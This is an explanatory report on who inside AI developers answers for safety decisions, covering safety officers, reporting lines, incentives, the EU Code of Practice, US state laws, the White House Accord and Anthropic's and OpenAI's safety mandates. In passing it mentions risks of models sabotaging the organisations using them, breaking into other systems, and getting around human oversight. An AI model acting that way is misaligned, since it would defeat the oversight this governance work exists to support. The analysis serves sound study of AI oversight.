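# Accountability for AI Safety Inside AI Developers: Safety Officers, Reporting Lines and Executive Incentives

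## What it means to be accountable for AI safety inside a company

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of these models could help people do serious harm, or could do harm through their own actions. Each developer must therefore decide who inside the company judges whether a model is safe enough to release, and who answers for that judgement afterwards. Banks and airlines faced versions of this question earlier, and much of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from them and from the study of public administration.

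Suppose a developer plans to release a model on Thursday. One of its tests measures whether the model gives a person with basic scientific training real help towards making a biological weapon. The score is below the company's limit in most runs but above it in a few, and the tester suspects that a patient user would get more out of the model than her scripts did. Two more weeks of testing might settle the question, but someone has to decide whether to sign off on the Thursday release.

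Responsibility here means doing the work. A tester, for example, is responsible for the test. Authority means the power to decide. Its formal version is a decision right, a written power to advise on, approve, block or overrule something such as a release. Accountability means answering for the result to someone who can judge it and impose consequences.

The tester has only responsibility. She can write down her doubt, but if nobody with the power to hold back the release has to reply, the doubt ends up as a caveat in an appendix. If a product head makes the decision and never has to explain it, the company has a case of "authority without consequence". *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) uses that phrase for model providers, who know the model best but do not live with everything that follows from its use. It fits an executive equally well. A safety officer, the named person in management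 who answers for carrying out the company's safety policy, can have the opposite problem. If he has to explain an accident but had no power to delay the launch, the company has in effect appointed someone to blame.

Accountability can also fail when a person has only two of the three. A research head who runs the tests and rules on the results is judging their own work unchecked if nobody is entitled to ask for their reasons. A chief executive who makes the decision and answers for it, but is far from the testing, relies on a summary, and the tester's suspicion may have been cut from an earlier draft.

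Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, requires the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" to decide together whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and, based on it, what the company may develop or deploy. They then send the decision, the assessment and the internal criticism of it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can elect board members. The approval procedure has no rule for what happens if the two disagree. This is the company's own account of its process, which may work differently in practice just before a launch.

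### Who answers, to whom, for what, and with what consequence

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is whoever receives the account, such as a superior, a court or a board. The actor must explain and justify what it did. The forum can question the actor and judge the answer, and the actor may suffer or benefit as a result. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies nearly the same test to AI systems themselves and finds that too many of them fail it.

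On this definition, publishing a test report does not make anyone accountable, because openness alone does not oblige any particular person to scrutinise the report. Bovens holds that a penalty need not be imposed, since the possibility of one is enough to distinguish being held to account from merely providing information.

Mashaw (2005), in *Structuring a "Dense Complexity"*, breaks any accountability arrangement into six questions: who, to whom, about what, through what process, by what standard and with what effect. Four of them give a workable definition for a company, with process and standard treated as part of what a person answers for. Mashaw also argues that the charge of being "unaccountable" is always false, since everyone answers to somebody for something. The product head in the Thursday case may well answer to the chief executive every week for dates and revenue. That arrangement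 probably works very well, but nobody has built an equally effective one for safety.

One team picks the data for an AI model, another trains it, and others test it, build filters and set the terms of access, so it can be hard to decide who should answer for a release. Bovens lists four options for a forum. It can hold to account the organisation as a whole, the person at the top on everyone's behalf, any member for the whole, or each person for their actual contribution. He considers the last option the fairest for imposing sanctions, though it also requires the most evidence about who did what. Naming a safety officer in advance avoids that difficulty, but it is fair only if the officer had a real part in the decision.

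A safety officer may have to answer to the chief executive, a board committee, a regulator and outside auditors. Each applies different criteria, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes, so the explanation "We shipped on time and within policy" may satisfy one and alarm another.

A safety officer could be accountable for outcomes, such as whether anyone used the model to make a weapon, or for his conduct, such as whether he read the tester's note and either ordered more runs or wrote down why he didn't. Outcomes are largely outside his control and may take years to appear. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) separates answerability, the duty to give one's reasons, from blameworthiness, and allows blame only if those reasons prove inadequate. That order suits ambiguous test results, where a sound decision can still turn out badly, but it depends on a record made at the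 time. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that developers publish a decision register for every release. Even a private register would let a board check the reasons an officer gives after an accident against those he recorded when he made the decision.

The **consequences** range from an awkward meeting to lost pay or dismissal, and include a veto, where the forum blocks or amends the decision. Bovens points out that people who expect a hostile hearing adjust their conduct beforehand, so a good part of the benefit should come before anyone signs off.

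### The three lines model and the people in it

Many industries divide risk work using the three lines model. *The IIA's Three Lines Model* (Institute of Internal Auditors, 2020) gives the current version.

The first line makes the product and manages its risks. At an AI developer this includes the research lead who sees the model answering dangerous questions and trains it further on curated examples, or limits who can use it. The second line provides expertise and challenges how the first line manages risk. A risk specialist would ask whether Thursday's test was hard enough, and whether the tester's scripts are a fair stand-in for a determined attacker. The third line is internal audit, whose employees work independently of management and report to the board. An internal auditor would look at how the company chooses its tests, without needing to rerun this one, and tell the board how far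 it can trust what the safety officer reports.

| Role | Usual part in a release | Place in the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chief executive | Takes or shares the final decision | Head of management, over the first and second lines |
| Research head | Runs training and much of the early testing | First line |
| Product head | Plans the launch and the terms of access | First line |
| Safety officer | Carries out the safety policy; advises on or approves the release | Mostly second line |
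| Advisory group | Senior staff who review the evidence and recommend | Usually second line |
| Board committee | Questions management on the whole board's behalf | Governing body |
| Internal auditors | Check whether the risk work is sound | Third line |
| External auditors | Check from outside the company | Outside the three lines |

The safety officer fits awkwardly into the three lines model. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) describes how AI companies could apply the model, and he places a legal team in the second line only if it supports others and has no decision-making power. By that standard, an officer who approves releases, as Anthropic's does, is partly in the first line. The IIA permits this overlap because its lines describe roles, not departments. But it also says that second-line staff are never fully independent of management, whatever their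 reporting line (the chain that determines who appoints, directs, appraises, pays and can dismiss a person). A board that hears about safety only from the safety officer is therefore still hearing from management, which is much of the case for internal audit.

Schuett also warns against splitting ultimate responsibility for AI risk between several executives, because sharing tends to dilute it. This is a reason to examine joint signatures carefully, although a joint signature may also give the safety officer a veto if both people really must agree.

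The model is popular, but it is unclear how much protection it gives. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, which Schuett cites, 75% of respondents familiar with the model said their organisation followed it. Yet he found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk, and in 2022 he could find no sign that the big technology companies or the AI laboratories had adopted it. Critics from banking say that the second line often lacks the skill to challenge the first, and may not notice that it sees only what the first line chooses to show. Another criticism is that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Schuett thinks none of this is a reason to abandon the model, and that its results depend mostly on how a company implements it. That seems fair, but it means that three lines on an organisation chart are weak evidence of safety. The model is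 more useful for spotting a risk that nobody is managing.

### The conflict of interest

The person who can delay a release usually works for people whom the company rewards for releasing. This matters even when everyone acts in good faith. Everyone can see that waiting would mean a missed date, disappointed customers and perhaps a rival's announcement. Going ahead carries a small chance of harm to strangers, and any harm might be impossible to trace to the release. The safety officer also knows that the chief executive who will read his recommendation may set his budget and write his appraisal.

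The person accountable for safety can receive distorted evidence. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, observes that the people who develop a model often run the evaluations during its training, and that they may play down worrying results, consciously or not. A separate team may test the model again before deployment. If the company has promised to pause when safeguards fall short, the high cost of pausing gives everyone involved a further reason to find the safeguards adequate.

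Anthropic's policy acknowledges that safety work is sometimes at cross-purposes with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". The company no longer commits to following its recommendations for the whole industry regardless of what other developers do. It argues that if careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the world may end up less safe. This could well be right, but it is also the most convenient argument for a company under commercial pressure, and the officer who has to judge whether it is sound or merely convenient is a company employee. When a comparison with the risks from other developers' models plays a major part in the case for going ahead, Anthropic requires the board and the Trust to explicitly approve the risk report.

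A company also has some interests that favor caution, since an accident can bring lawsuits and damage its reputation. Outside auditors are more independent, but Schuett notes that they may lack context and that companies may not want to show them sensitive research. A company can't have a reviewer who knows everything the research team knows and has no ties to the company. But it can choose which roles have the conflict of interest, and whether anyone outside the release decision is able to notice it.

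### Why a model has no manual, and what developers write instead

Managers in older industries also feel commercial pressure, but they can usually check a product against a document. Engineers write down what an aircraft part should do under a given load, and after a failure investigators compare the part with the specification. AI developers train a model's behaviour rather than specifying it line by line. They choose data and a training objective, and an automatic process adjusts billions of numerical settings until the model scores well. They may also write down how they want the model to behave, as Anthropic does in a public "constitution", but they have to test the model to find out what it will do. Schuett explains that overall performance improves smoothly with more data and computing power, while particular abilities can appear abruptly (some researchers doubt that the jumps are real),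 and that nobody can feasibly test for all of them. So nobody can settle Thursday's result by consulting a manual, and whoever signs is accepting a residual risk, meaning what remains after the safeguards, on incomplete evidence about its size.

AI developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how the company assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), that first version matched levels of capability to required safeguards and committed the company to pause if the safeguards were not ready and to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer. OpenAI calls its equivalent a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its a Frontier Safety Framework. These frameworks usually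 contain methods for finding and measuring risks, thresholds that trigger action, safeguards, conditions for a pause, and some account of who decides.

That last part tends to be weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may do better or worse in practice. The wording of these commitments matters more for accountability than the scores do. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies attach phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" to serious steps such as pausing development, and that it is often unclear who holds the final decision or a veto. If Thursday's developer has promised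 only that it "may consider" a delay, the person who signs could hardly break that promise.

A company can also change the standard it is held to. Anthropic's policy has gone through nine versions in under three years. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who sign off the risk assessments, also propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Frequent revision is reasonable while knowledge advances this quickly, but it means the company sets its own standard. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since used frameworks like this one as a basis for regulation, so companies are losing control over part of the standard.

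## What laws and pledges require a developer to set up

California can now fine a large AI developer for breaking its own safety framework, so what the framework says about who decides on a release is legally enforceable. But the state lets the company write that part, and most governments that have acted so far do much the same. Anyone setting up a safety officer's post needs to know whether each law or pledge requires the developer to name a person, to whom that person reports, whether it covers pay and other incentives, and who outside the company does the checking. The most detailed provisions are in a European Union document that companies can choose whether to sign.

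### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or humans losing control of a model. One way to meet that requirement is to follow the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code on these risks, along with a statement from the experts who led the drafting. They assumed that this part would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

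Commitment 8 covers who inside the company is responsible for the risks. A board committee or another independent body oversees the process. The executives who run research or product development manage the risks and lead the response to serious incidents. At least one other executive supports and monitors that work and carries out risk assessments. Someone such as a head of internal audit gives the board assurance that the process is adequate. This structure is close to the three lines model, with specific posts assigned to each line.

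The monitoring executive is the Code's closest equivalent to a safety officer (its examples are a chief risk officer and a vice president for the safety framework). The Code's one firm condition is that this person "must not also be responsible" for core business that may produce the risk, such as research or product development. A chief scientist who is also head of safety would not meet this condition. The wording probably does allow the monitoring executive to approve releases, since approving a product isn't the same as developing it, but the executive would then be monitoring a process whose main decision they help make.

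Even signatories have some room in how they assign responsibilities, which they must define and spread across the company "as suitable" for its structure. A company that adopts the whole arrangement as written is presumed to have complied, while one that prefers a different structure probably has to defend it. In smaller companies, a single director can take on oversight, and the board can provide its own assurance by periodically reviewing the process.

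The Code is much less detailed about the reporting line. It places the monitoring executive in senior management but does not specify who appoints, appraises, pays or can dismiss them. Only the assurance role has an explicit line to the board. A developer could therefore fully satisfy Commitment 8 with a safety officer whose job and bonus depend on the chief executive.

The Code does better on resources. The company's management bodies must oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to everyone with an assigned responsibility. Computing power matters because safety tests on a large model compete with training runs and paying customers for the same chips. An officer who wants two more weeks of testing may have the staff and the authority to order it but no chips to run it on. The Code sets no amounts, though, and requires only that resources be "appropriate" to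 the risks.

Incentives are mentioned once, in Measure 8.3, which commits signatories to a healthy risk culture. One example it gives is setting incentives and giving risk staff enough independence to discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessment. Other examples include anonymous surveys, internal reporting channels that people use, and no retaliation against staff who take concerns to the authorities. Since these are only examples, a developer could point to its surveys without changing its bonus scheme.

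The wording on incentives also applies to "staff involved in systemic risk assessment and mitigation". A narrow reading covers the testers and the safety officer but not the product head whose bonus depends on the launch date. A broader reading would include the product head, who is responsible for part of the risk under the same commitment. The broader reading seems more sensible to me, but a company could defend either.

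The Code is stronger on record-keeping. A signatory's framework must describe how the company allocates responsibility. Before a release, the developer writes a report for the EU's AI Office that justifies accepting the remaining risk, lists the conditions under which that justification would fail, and describes how the company decided to go ahead. A periodic review, held at least yearly once a model is on the market, must list any times the company did not follow its framework and explain why. These records come close to the decision register that *Who Can Say No?* proposes, except that the regulator sees the full version and the public gets at most a summary.

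Signatories bring in independent external evaluators or explain why an exception applies. The Code's definition of independence rules out any financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, but does not specify whether an ordinary fee counts as financial dependence. A large firm with hundreds of clients would probably qualify, but a small testing firm that relies on contracts from two AI companies might not. Much of the relevant expertise is in small firms.

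Signing the Code of Practice is optional, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that providers may show compliance with the AI Act by other means. Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta did not sign, but the Act still binds both.

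The Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the Act since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market. An unclear chain of responsibility alone would probably not justify a fine, because the Act's underlying duty is to assess and reduce risk, and Commitment 8 is a means to that end.

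The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* lists the requests' safety topics as security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. That list does not include who holds which responsibility.

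### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and comply with a safety framework covering ten subjects, one of which is "internal governance practices" to ensure that the company carries out the rest (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law does not require a named officer or a reporting line, and it has no provisions on pay.

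But it does make a company's own promises enforceable. Suppose a framework requires the safety officer to approve every release, and the company ships a model without that approval. The state's attorney general could then sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Vaguer wording would leave little to sue over, so the law gives a cautious legal department a reason to keep the passage on decision-making vague. Stelling and colleagues found that this is already the weak spot in these documents. A company can also rewrite its framework, provided it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

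SB 53 may do more for the safety officer through its whistleblower rules. These protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which should normally include him. The developer may not retaliate against him for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior that its activities pose a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, or that it has broken the law, if he has reasonable cause to believe so. If he later sues and shows that his disclosure contributed to his dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed him anyway. That standard is demanding enough to give a chief executive reason to hesitate before removing a troublesome safety officer.

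Large developers must also run an anonymous channel for the same employees. The company must give anyone who uses it monthly updates, and share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least every quarter, excluding any officer or director accused of wrongdoing in a report from receiving that report. This gives a tester whose doubts were left out of the release summary a legal route to the board that bypasses her managers. To use it, she must believe in good faith that the danger is specific and substantial, or that the company has violated SB 53's rules for developers, for instance by ignoring its own framework. An ambiguous test score alone might not qualify, and a quarterly report could reach the board long after the launch.

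The law mainly requires disclosure about outside checks. A developer must describe its approach to using third parties and report how far they were involved with each new model. Truthfully reporting no involvement might satisfy the second requirement, though it would seem inconsistent with a framework that promised outside testing. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) mentions new California laws, signed in October 2026, that create a process for validating AI auditors.

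New York at first came closer to requiring a named person. The governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and DLA Piper (2025) described the text at the time as requiring developers to "designate senior personnel responsible for ensuring compliance". An amendment she had negotiated with lawmakers removed that duty. She signed it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It replaced the original article with a new one, much of which uses the wording of California's law.

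The new text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, keeps the phrase about internal governance practices. It also requires a large developer to give the state a point of contact and two substitutes. The contact receives government inquiries, which a junior lawyer could do without seeing any test results. Unlike the contact requirement, the original clause would have made someone senior responsible for compliance, although a company might have met it by naming its general counsel.

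In other respects New York is somewhat stricter than California. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, and must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law from 1 January 2027 and can write rules, including rules on further reporting. It might use that power to ask who holds the safety post, but it is unclear whether it could require a company to create one. The new article has no equivalent of California's whistleblower rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that New York's law, unlike California's, expressly lets a developer argue that somebody else caused the harm.

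Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. It is less clear how much the law affects a company's own chain of command. An auditor can compare what a company did with what it promised, but if the company's framework doesn't specify who makes decisions, the auditor has little to compare on that point.

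The FRONTIER Act, pending in Congress, would cover internal risk management, corporate governance and third-party evaluation, according to Crowell & Moring's summary. The summary does not mention a named officer or personal duties for managers.

### Voluntary pledges, from Seoul to the White House

Before any of these laws took effect, sixteen companies made similar promises at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. They agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary pledges that the British and South Korean governments announced. The companies pledged to publish safety frameworks, develop internal accountability and governance arrangements, and assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to those arrangements. Each company could decide what the roles were, and there was no penalty for breaking the pledges.

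The pledge mattered mostly for the legislation that followed it. When California legislated in 2025, its lawmakers noted that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that some were not reporting enough. They made the frameworks a legal duty. They did not include the pledge's sentence about assigning roles, and state law covers that idea only through the phrase "internal governance practices".

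The latest pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI in general.) The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Meta has accepted the accord's oversight arrangements but has not signed the EU Code, while Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral AI have signed the Code but not the accord.

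The Accord has four layers, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and prevent it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the controls and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside assessors.

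A company doesn't have to name anyone. It could staff the second layer, which is a team, without making any one member answer for the team's conclusions. The fourth layer is more useful because it gives the people who run and check the controls a reporting line to the board. Neither state law provides one, except through California's whistleblower channel. The line is only for information, so the chief executive can still appoint the team's head, set the budget and decide the bonuses.

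The Accord set no deadlines, but the White House supplied some on 3 December after a meeting with the six companies. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. The date for the board committee is only a target, since each company "will aim to" have the committee meet by 31 January to review compliance, according to the statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

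These dates are close, so we will know fairly soon whether the companies meant what they signed, but hiring an auditor is the easy part. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The Accord also doesn't set a common testing method or provide for a government-appointed auditor. The signatories will meet to agree on standards among themselves, which Crowell & Moring think could raise antitrust concerns.

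The auditor's task has also changed slightly. The Accord describes an auditor who assesses whether a company's controls work, but in the December statement the companies hire one "to monitor model safety" alongside the internal team. Monitoring a model is management's job, and an auditor who does it may have to assess their own work. The change could just be loose drafting, but a company writing the contract this month would do well to follow the Accord's September wording.

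*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord as voluntary, but it may still have some legal effect through California's SB 53. That law forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A company that announced an independent audit and never commissioned one could therefore violate SB 53, although openly abandoning the Accord would not.

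### Names, pay and personal consequences

China does have some providers name a person responsible for algorithm security. Its provisions on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, make providers responsible for algorithm security and require them to employ suitable specialist staff. Services that could sway public opinion must also register their algorithms with the internet regulator, and the registration form is where they name the responsible person. Later rules extended registration to services that generate text, images and other media. The regime was built largely around online content. It gives the regulator a contact, but it doesn't give that person the power to stop a release.

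None of the Western instruments goes even that far for a named individual, and they address incentives even less. Only the EU Code mentions them, as one example in a list. SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and the Accord do not require a developer to tie a bonus to safety, defer it until a model has a track record, or recover it after a failure. Their penalties fall on the company, so an executive could collect a full bonus for an on-time launch in the same year that the company was fined for it.

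The American fines are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue at which California starts to treat a developer as large, and a far smaller share of the biggest companies' revenue, although fines for multiple violations can add up. The EU's fine of 3% of turnover is a much larger threat. It gives boards a reason to ask what their executives are paid to do, but the law doesn't require them to ask.

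A developer is free to adopt a stronger arrangement, and the most effective place to record it is probably its published framework. If the framework gives the safety officer a veto or a reporting line to the board, California can penalise the company for ignoring that provision, and from January New York can too. The risk of a penalty gives a safety officer good reason to want the provision, but it may well lead the company's lawyers to object.

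| Instrument | Named role | Reporting line | Incentives | Outside checks | Force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code, Commitment 8 | Executive who monitors risk and does not run research or product | To the board for assurance; unspecified for the monitoring executive | One example of a healthy culture | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Voluntary; the AI Act behind it binds, with fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
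| California SB 53 | None | None, but anonymous staff reports reach directors quarterly | None | Disclosure of third-party involvement | Binding since 1 January 2026; up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Contact points only | None | None | Disclosure of third-party involvement | Binding from 1 January 2027; up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Binding from the start of 2027 |
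| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Roles left to each company | None | None | Disclosure of how outsiders take part | Voluntary; no penalty |
| White House Accord | Internal team, no named person | Reports to an independent board committee | None | External auditor, hired by 31 December 2026 | Voluntary; no penalty |
| China's algorithm provisions | Person responsible for algorithm security, through registration | None | None | Registration with the regulator | Binding since March 2022; modest fines |

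## Defining the safety officer's duties and powers

The law leaves the post almost entirely to the developer, so a safety officer's authority depends on a mandate of a page or two that the company writes itself. The mandate needs to settle which risks the officer is responsible for, which decisions need their agreement, whether they can stop a decision, who can overrule them, what they can spend and who acts when they are away. Few published mandates cover all of this. Anthropic's is among the more detailed, but even it has gaps that anyone drafting a mandate should try to avoid.

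### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) makes one designated member of staff responsible for carrying out the policy. The Responsible Scaling Officer has six duties, and the list is open-ended:

1. Propose updates to the policy as needed.
2. Approve relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments.
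3. Review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy.
4. Oversee the policy's implementation, including the allocation of sufficient resources.
5. Receive and address reports that the company may have broken the policy.
6. Make judgement calls on what the policy means and how it applies.

In October 2024, Anthropic gave the role to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. He succeeded Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, who was then chief technology officer. Kaplan probably still holds the role. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz counts the chief science officer among the people who can veto big advances under the 2026 policy. But in a November 2026 post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish wrote that he leads "much of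 our safety work". He did not give an officer's title. A company can make clear to outsiders who holds the role by naming the officer in its policy and updating the name when the officer changes.

The main approval procedure is for the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Specialists assess the risks and write a draft, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the officer then decide jointly on the report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve it only if a major reason for the decision to go ahead is "marginal risk analysis", the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the risks other developers' models already pose.

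The policy doesn't specify who judges whether that argument played a major role. Presumably the chief executive and the officer do, so they would decide whether their own decision needs anyone else's approval.

The joint approval procedure also leaves a gap between Risk Reports, which do not accompany each new model. When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis, but the joint approval procedure applies only to Risk Reports. On a literal reading, a release between reports needs only the safety officer's approval, under his general duties. The chief executive surely takes part in any big launch, but an auditor checking compliance with the written policy would find no requirement for a joint signature.

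### Which risks and which decisions

The officer is responsible for the policy, so he answers for the risks it covers, which are AI that helps with chemical and biological weapons, AI that might sabotage the organisations relying on it, and AI that automates research and development. The policy sets no threshold for cyberattacks, which Anthropic covers in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework written in response to California's SB 53. A model that is very good at breaking into computers could therefore fall outside the officer's written duties, unless the company has extended them elsewhere.

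The *Frontier Governance Framework* that OpenAI (2026) published in May has a wider scope. It covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control over a model. Its definition of severe harm includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. But OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory, so whoever is responsible for that risk has no settled limit to enforce.

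Using separate documents also affects what a regulator can enforce. Anthropic meets SB 53 through its compliance framework, but the officer's powers are in its voluntary policy. If the compliance framework doesn't repeat them, the state may have no direct way to penalise a release that the officer never approved. OpenAI's legal document refers to an appendix of its older Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on a deployment, so a regulator could at least argue that the appendix is enforceable too.

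A mandate that covers only public release takes effect late, after the company has trained the model and when its own staff may have used it for months. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developer is willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. Anthropic, where Amodei is chief executive, has recently made two such decisions well before any release. It postponed the start of training for its next flagship model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve protection against theft of the model and control over its behaviour, according to the Russian news site The Geek (*Создатели Claude отложили обучение новой нейросети из-за опасений за безопасность*). It also barred staff from using a new frontier model for research on more powerful models during the first 14 days after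 training, with an exemption for safety research.

Somebody will have to judge in January whether the protection is good enough for work to begin. Anthropic's safety officer probably has a say in that decision because he approves "relevant" development decisions as well as deployment, whereas an officer whose powers begin at release would have no say.

Most mandates are weaker on the internal use of models. Anthropic's policy gives the company up to 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that a model it is using internally poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, relays a complaint from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal use. OpenAI's governance framework covers internal use "in some cases", where a model might get around human oversight. OpenAI's *Preparedness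 Framework* goes further and requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches its "Critical" capability level, even if the company does not plan to release it.

Contracts are an easily overlooked source of pressure on the safety officer. If the sales team promises a partner access by 1 March, the company will pay for any later delay, and colleagues will cite that cost whenever the officer asks for more tests. Anthropic has its officer review major contracts, so he at least sees them, but a right to review is weaker than a right to refuse. A better rule would require every such contract to make delivery conditional on safety approval.

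### Advice, joint approval and the power to block

The differences between advising on, blocking and jointly approving a release are clearest when the deadline arrives. Suppose a model is due for release on Thursday and has a borderline result on a biology test. If the safety officer can only advise, the model ships on schedule unless somebody senior acts on the advice. If he can block the release, the model ships unless he uses that power, in which case everyone knows who stopped the launch. If the release needs both his signature and the chief executive's, it waits until he is satisfied, and he doesn't have to confront anybody. Joint approval therefore requires the least courage from the officer, which is a good reason to prefer it.

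OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, oversees the Preparedness Framework and recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership, which the framework's appendix defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, can approve or reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions, and the appendix lets the board reverse them.

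A group can bring in more kinds of expertise than one officer, and it doesn't stop working when one member leaves. But it is harder to hold to account, because each member can truthfully say the recommendation was the group's, so the record of its advice matters a good deal. OpenAI's governance framework requires the company to document why a model's remaining risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make them unacceptable. Recommendations from the advisory group and outside experts inform this justification "as available and appropriate". That phrase might apply only to the experts or also to the advisory group. OpenAI could remove the doubt by requiring a written recommendation from the group for every release, and written reasons from leadership whenever it rejects one.

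Anthropic's policy says that the chief executive and the safety officer "will make the ultimate determination". This joint decision looks stronger, since a natural reading is that both must agree, but the officer has a veto only if the chief executive reads it that way too. Mowshowitz counts the veto points among the few commitments in the policy that matter, but notes that the company can change the text at any time, so the arrangement depends on trust.

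The board is the obvious place to send a disagreement, but the chief executive sits on it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists Dario Amodei as a director and Daniela Amodei, the company's president, as chair. The Trust can elect a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders, including Kaplan, jointly control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. He may therefore be harder to push aside than an ordinary employee, but a successor who isn't a founder will not have this advantage. A written rule would help the successor more. It could require the company to hold the release, send both people's reasons to the directors who don't work for the company, and give those directors a week to decide.

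Anthropic already has one rule that makes a check hard to avoid. When a Risk Report covers a sufficiently capable model, Anthropic must get an external review if the officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust finds that the company withheld too much from the public version for an outside researcher to judge the conclusions. Any one of the four can make that finding alone. A developer could treat borderline test results the same way and let any one of several people trigger the slower procedure.

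### What the other developers' mandates provide

Most other developers give the decision to a committee or a layer of management. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework leaves approval of safety plans to "appropriate" governance bodies and lists three internal councils as examples, so a reader can't tell which of them would decide on a given model. Microsoft's February 2025 document gives the decision to the executive officers responsible for its AI governance programme, or their delegates. Under Meta's framework of the same month, researchers and reviewers assess the remaining risk, and a leadership team approves the model, asks for more tests or requires stronger safeguards.

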